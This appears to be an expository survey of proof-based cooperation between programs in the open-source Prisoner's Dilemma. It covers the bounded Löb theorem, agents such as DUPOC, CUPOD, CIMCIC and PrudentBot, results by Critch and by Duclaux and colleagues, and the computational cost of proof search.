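When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, let p(k) be "DUPOC with limit k cooperates with its copy". The program's code gives □[k]p(k) → p(k), so by the bounded Löb theorem both copies cooperate for all sufficiently large k. The same argument with "defects" in place of "cooperates" shows that two CUPODs defect.

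Few people expect this. Critch and colleagues put the DUPOC question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several presentations, and let them discuss it in small groups for about five minutes. Around 95% guessed that the search would run out and DUPOC would defect. The poll was informal, but Critch had similarly reported in 2016 that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists had got the question wrong at first, as he had, or had given an invalid argument. The usual mistake is to picture an endless regress in which DUPOC must prove that DUPOC proves that DUPOC proves something. The proof avoids the regress because ψ refers to itself.

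DUPOC cooperates with its copy and CUPOD defects against its own, even though CUPOD looks like the nicer program. If S is sound, CUPOD never defects against a cooperator, whereas DUPOC only ensures that nobody exploits it. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions should move from CUPOD-like policies to DUPOC-like ones before revealing their inner workings.

The programs need not be copies or have the same limit. But a proof about an opponent may have to mention the opponent's limit n, and if n is enormous, writing it out could use up the other program's k symbols. Critch therefore considers programs that add an allowance G(ℓ) to their limit, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. Any two such programs cooperate if their limits are large enough and each provably cooperates whenever it finds a proof, within its extended limit, that the other cooperates. Under the four conditions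 above, an allowance of slightly more than 6ℓ² meets the theorem's requirement.

The programs can also cooperate without a proof that the other is certain to cooperate. A probabilistic version of DUPOC searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q itself. If q is at least 1/2 and the limit on proof length is large enough, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.8 when q = 0.9.

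Critch and colleagues find the proof of the theorem somewhat unsatisfying, because ψ has no obvious meaning for the agents. They conjecture that one can prove Löb's theorem without it, by constructing a proof of a sentence C that refers to itself as follows:

1. This proof is a proof of C.
2. So C is provable.
3. By assumption, if C is provable, then C.
4. So C.

This is the first of the ten open problems in their paper. Duclaux and colleagues take up four of the ten, but not this one. Their own development still uses the diagonal lemma.

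### Proofs of conditionals

*CIMCIC* cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Like the comparing agent and modal UDT, it searches for a proof of a conditional about its own action. It is unexploitable if S is sound, because when it cooperates, the conditional and its premise are both true, so the opponent cooperates too.

Critch and colleagues use the bounded Löb theorem to prove that two CIMCICs cooperate for large k, and that CIMCIC and DUPOC do too. CIMCIC needs the theorem against DUPOC but not against an exact copy, because the conditional then has the form φ → φ.

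Another program, *DIMCID*, defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. Critch and colleagues gave as an easy exercise that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues show that this is wrong, and that for large k DIMCID defects against every program. A proof that DIMCID defects can be turned into a proof of the conditional by adding a few symbols, since it shows that the premise "DIMCID cooperates" is false. DIMCID would find this second proof and defect. By the bounded Löb theorem, a proof that DIMCID defects therefore exists, whatever the opponent does. This is the 5-and-10 problem again, since the spurious proof exists even when proof length is limited.

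### When a search has to fail

DUPOC against CUPOD is easy without a limit. Let A be "DUPOC cooperates" and B "CUPOD cooperates". Then A ↔ □B and B ↔ ¬□¬A, and the rank table, worked out here, is short:

| Rank | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | defects |
| 1 | defects | cooperates |
| 2 | defects | cooperates |

So DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Both searches fail, and each program takes its default action.

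Critch and colleagues could only conjecture that the same result holds with a limit on proof length. In the unlimited game, PA cannot prove that a search fails, so neither program can prove that the other has fallen back on its default. A limited search is a finite computation, so if it fails, S can prove this by checking every string of at most k symbols. That proof is far longer than k symbols, but there might be a shorter one. CUPOD would defect if it found a proof of at most k symbols that DUPOC's search fails, and DUPOC would cooperate if it found such a proof about CUPOD's search.

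Symmetry alone does not settle how DUPOC and CUPOD play against each other. The two programs are mirror images, which suggests that they make opposite moves. DUPOC would then defect and CUPOD would cooperate, since DUPOC is unexploitable. But Critch and colleagues point out that the letters C and D are not swapped inside the proof checker, so a proof about one letter could be longer than the matching proof about the other.

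Duclaux and colleagues remove this obstacle by designing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. They add two constants to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the constants throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. DUPOC's search therefore succeeds exactly when CUPOD's does, and the programs make opposite moves. This proves the conjecture for every k, not just for large k, but only in their system. The argument doesn't carry over to a system that encodes the two actions differently.

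Most pairs of programs lack this symmetry, and then the result may depend on how long a proof S needs to show that a search fails. That proof is sometimes longer than the limit of the search itself. Consider a small version of the chicken rule, a program that cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that it defects, and otherwise defects. If S is sound, there is no such proof, so the search fails and the program defects. But S cannot prove that the search fails and derive the program's defection from this within k symbols.

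Duclaux and colleagues trace the remaining difficulty to a question about consistency. For each n, S proves that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that proving this takes at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is open whether about n symbols are enough. The twelve programs in their library form 78 pairings, including each program with itself. They determined the results of 69, and the other nine depend on questions of this kind.

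The next table compares some results with and without a limit. The second column was derived for this report from the definitions, and the third lists results proved by Critch et al. and Duclaux et al.

| Match | Without a limit | With the same limit k for both |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC and DUPOC | both cooperate | same for large k |
| CUPOD and CUPOD | both defect | same for large k |
| DUPOC and CIMCIC | both cooperate | same for large k |
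| DUPOC and DIMCID | both defect | same for large k |
| DUPOC and CUPOD | only CUPOD cooperates | same for every k in the symmetric system |
| CUPOD and CIMCIC | only CUPOD cooperates | depends on proof lengths |
| PrudentBot and PrudentBot | both cooperate | depends on proof lengths |

Barasz and colleagues let PrudentBot use PA+1 to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but the version in the table uses a single theory and a single limit on proof length. If the required proof fits within the limit, two PrudentBots cooperate. Otherwise, they defect.

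A larger limit for this one condition avoids the problem, by an argument worked out for this report. Let PrudentBot search up to k symbols for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and up to K symbols, where K is exponentially larger than k, for a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Suppose the opponent is a copy of PrudentBot. Against DefectBot, the copy searches for a proof of at most k symbols that DefectBot cooperates. If it finds none, checking every string of at most k symbols proves this, and therefore that the copy defects, within the limit K. If it finds one, S is inconsistent and has a short proof of everything, including that the copy defects. Both cases can be formalized in S, so S proves that the condition about DefectBot holds. The bounded Löb theorem then shows that the two PrudentBots cooperate for large k.

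### The cost of searching

The number of strings grows exponentially with their length. The sample code of Critch and colleagues tries every string of printable characters in alphabetical order. Python, the language they use, has 100 such characters, so there are 10²⁰ strings of ten characters. Checking them all at a billion strings per second would take about 3,000 years, and even a proof about DefectBot needs more than ten characters.

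Caspar Oesterheld objected in 2019 to the computation that proof search requires and argued that programs should simulate each other instead. A program such as εGroundedFairBot needs no proof search, but it does slightly worse against defectors because it cooperates unconditionally with probability ε. With ε = 0.01, it averages 0.99 against DefectBot, while DUPOC gets 1. According to Levine, supporters of simulation also consider it more robust and less mind-bending than arguments from Löb's theorem.

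Critch and colleagues reply that the bounded Löb theorem does not depend on the order in which a program checks proofs. If both DUPOCs start with the proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. They also suggest that proof search can be more efficient than simulation if it first tries statements that resolve many levels of mutual reasoning at once. But the proof has to fit the two programs' actual code, so gaining speed this way limits how much the programs may vary. Changing the order also helps only when there is a proof to find. Against a defector, DUPOC still checks every string up to its length limit before it defects.

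Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DUPOCs with a well-guided search could run on an ordinary computer, halt, and cooperate with each other. Duclaux and colleagues do not test this. Their Lean library contains the programs and proofs of how the programs behave, but nobody runs the searches, which would be impractical. Levine proposes the more modest experiment of searching for proofs in a weak system for two specific programs and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

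### Does every modal agent have a limited version?

In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Critch wrote that it seemed inevitable that the other agents of Barasz and colleagues would have versions with limited proof length, and that perhaps every theorem of GL would too. By 2022 he and his co-authors were more cautious. They called the approach highly promising, but found it unclear whether existing results in logic were adequate for limited versions of all modal agents.

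They asked for a version of GL that tracks proof lengths. Bárász and Herreshoff's program works out what two unlimited agents do. With such a version of GL, one could extend the program to also report how large a limit each agent needs.

Adding a limit to a modal agent's definition is easy, but it is hard to show that the agent then behaves as it did without one. The nine undecided pairings suggest that the caution of 2022 was justified. In the rank table, moving from PA to PA+1 is enough to prove that certain searches fail. With limits, the PrudentBot argument above replaces that move with an exponentially larger search. Agents that rely on PA+2 or higher theories might need another exponential increase for each step beyond PA+1, but the argument covers only PrudentBot.
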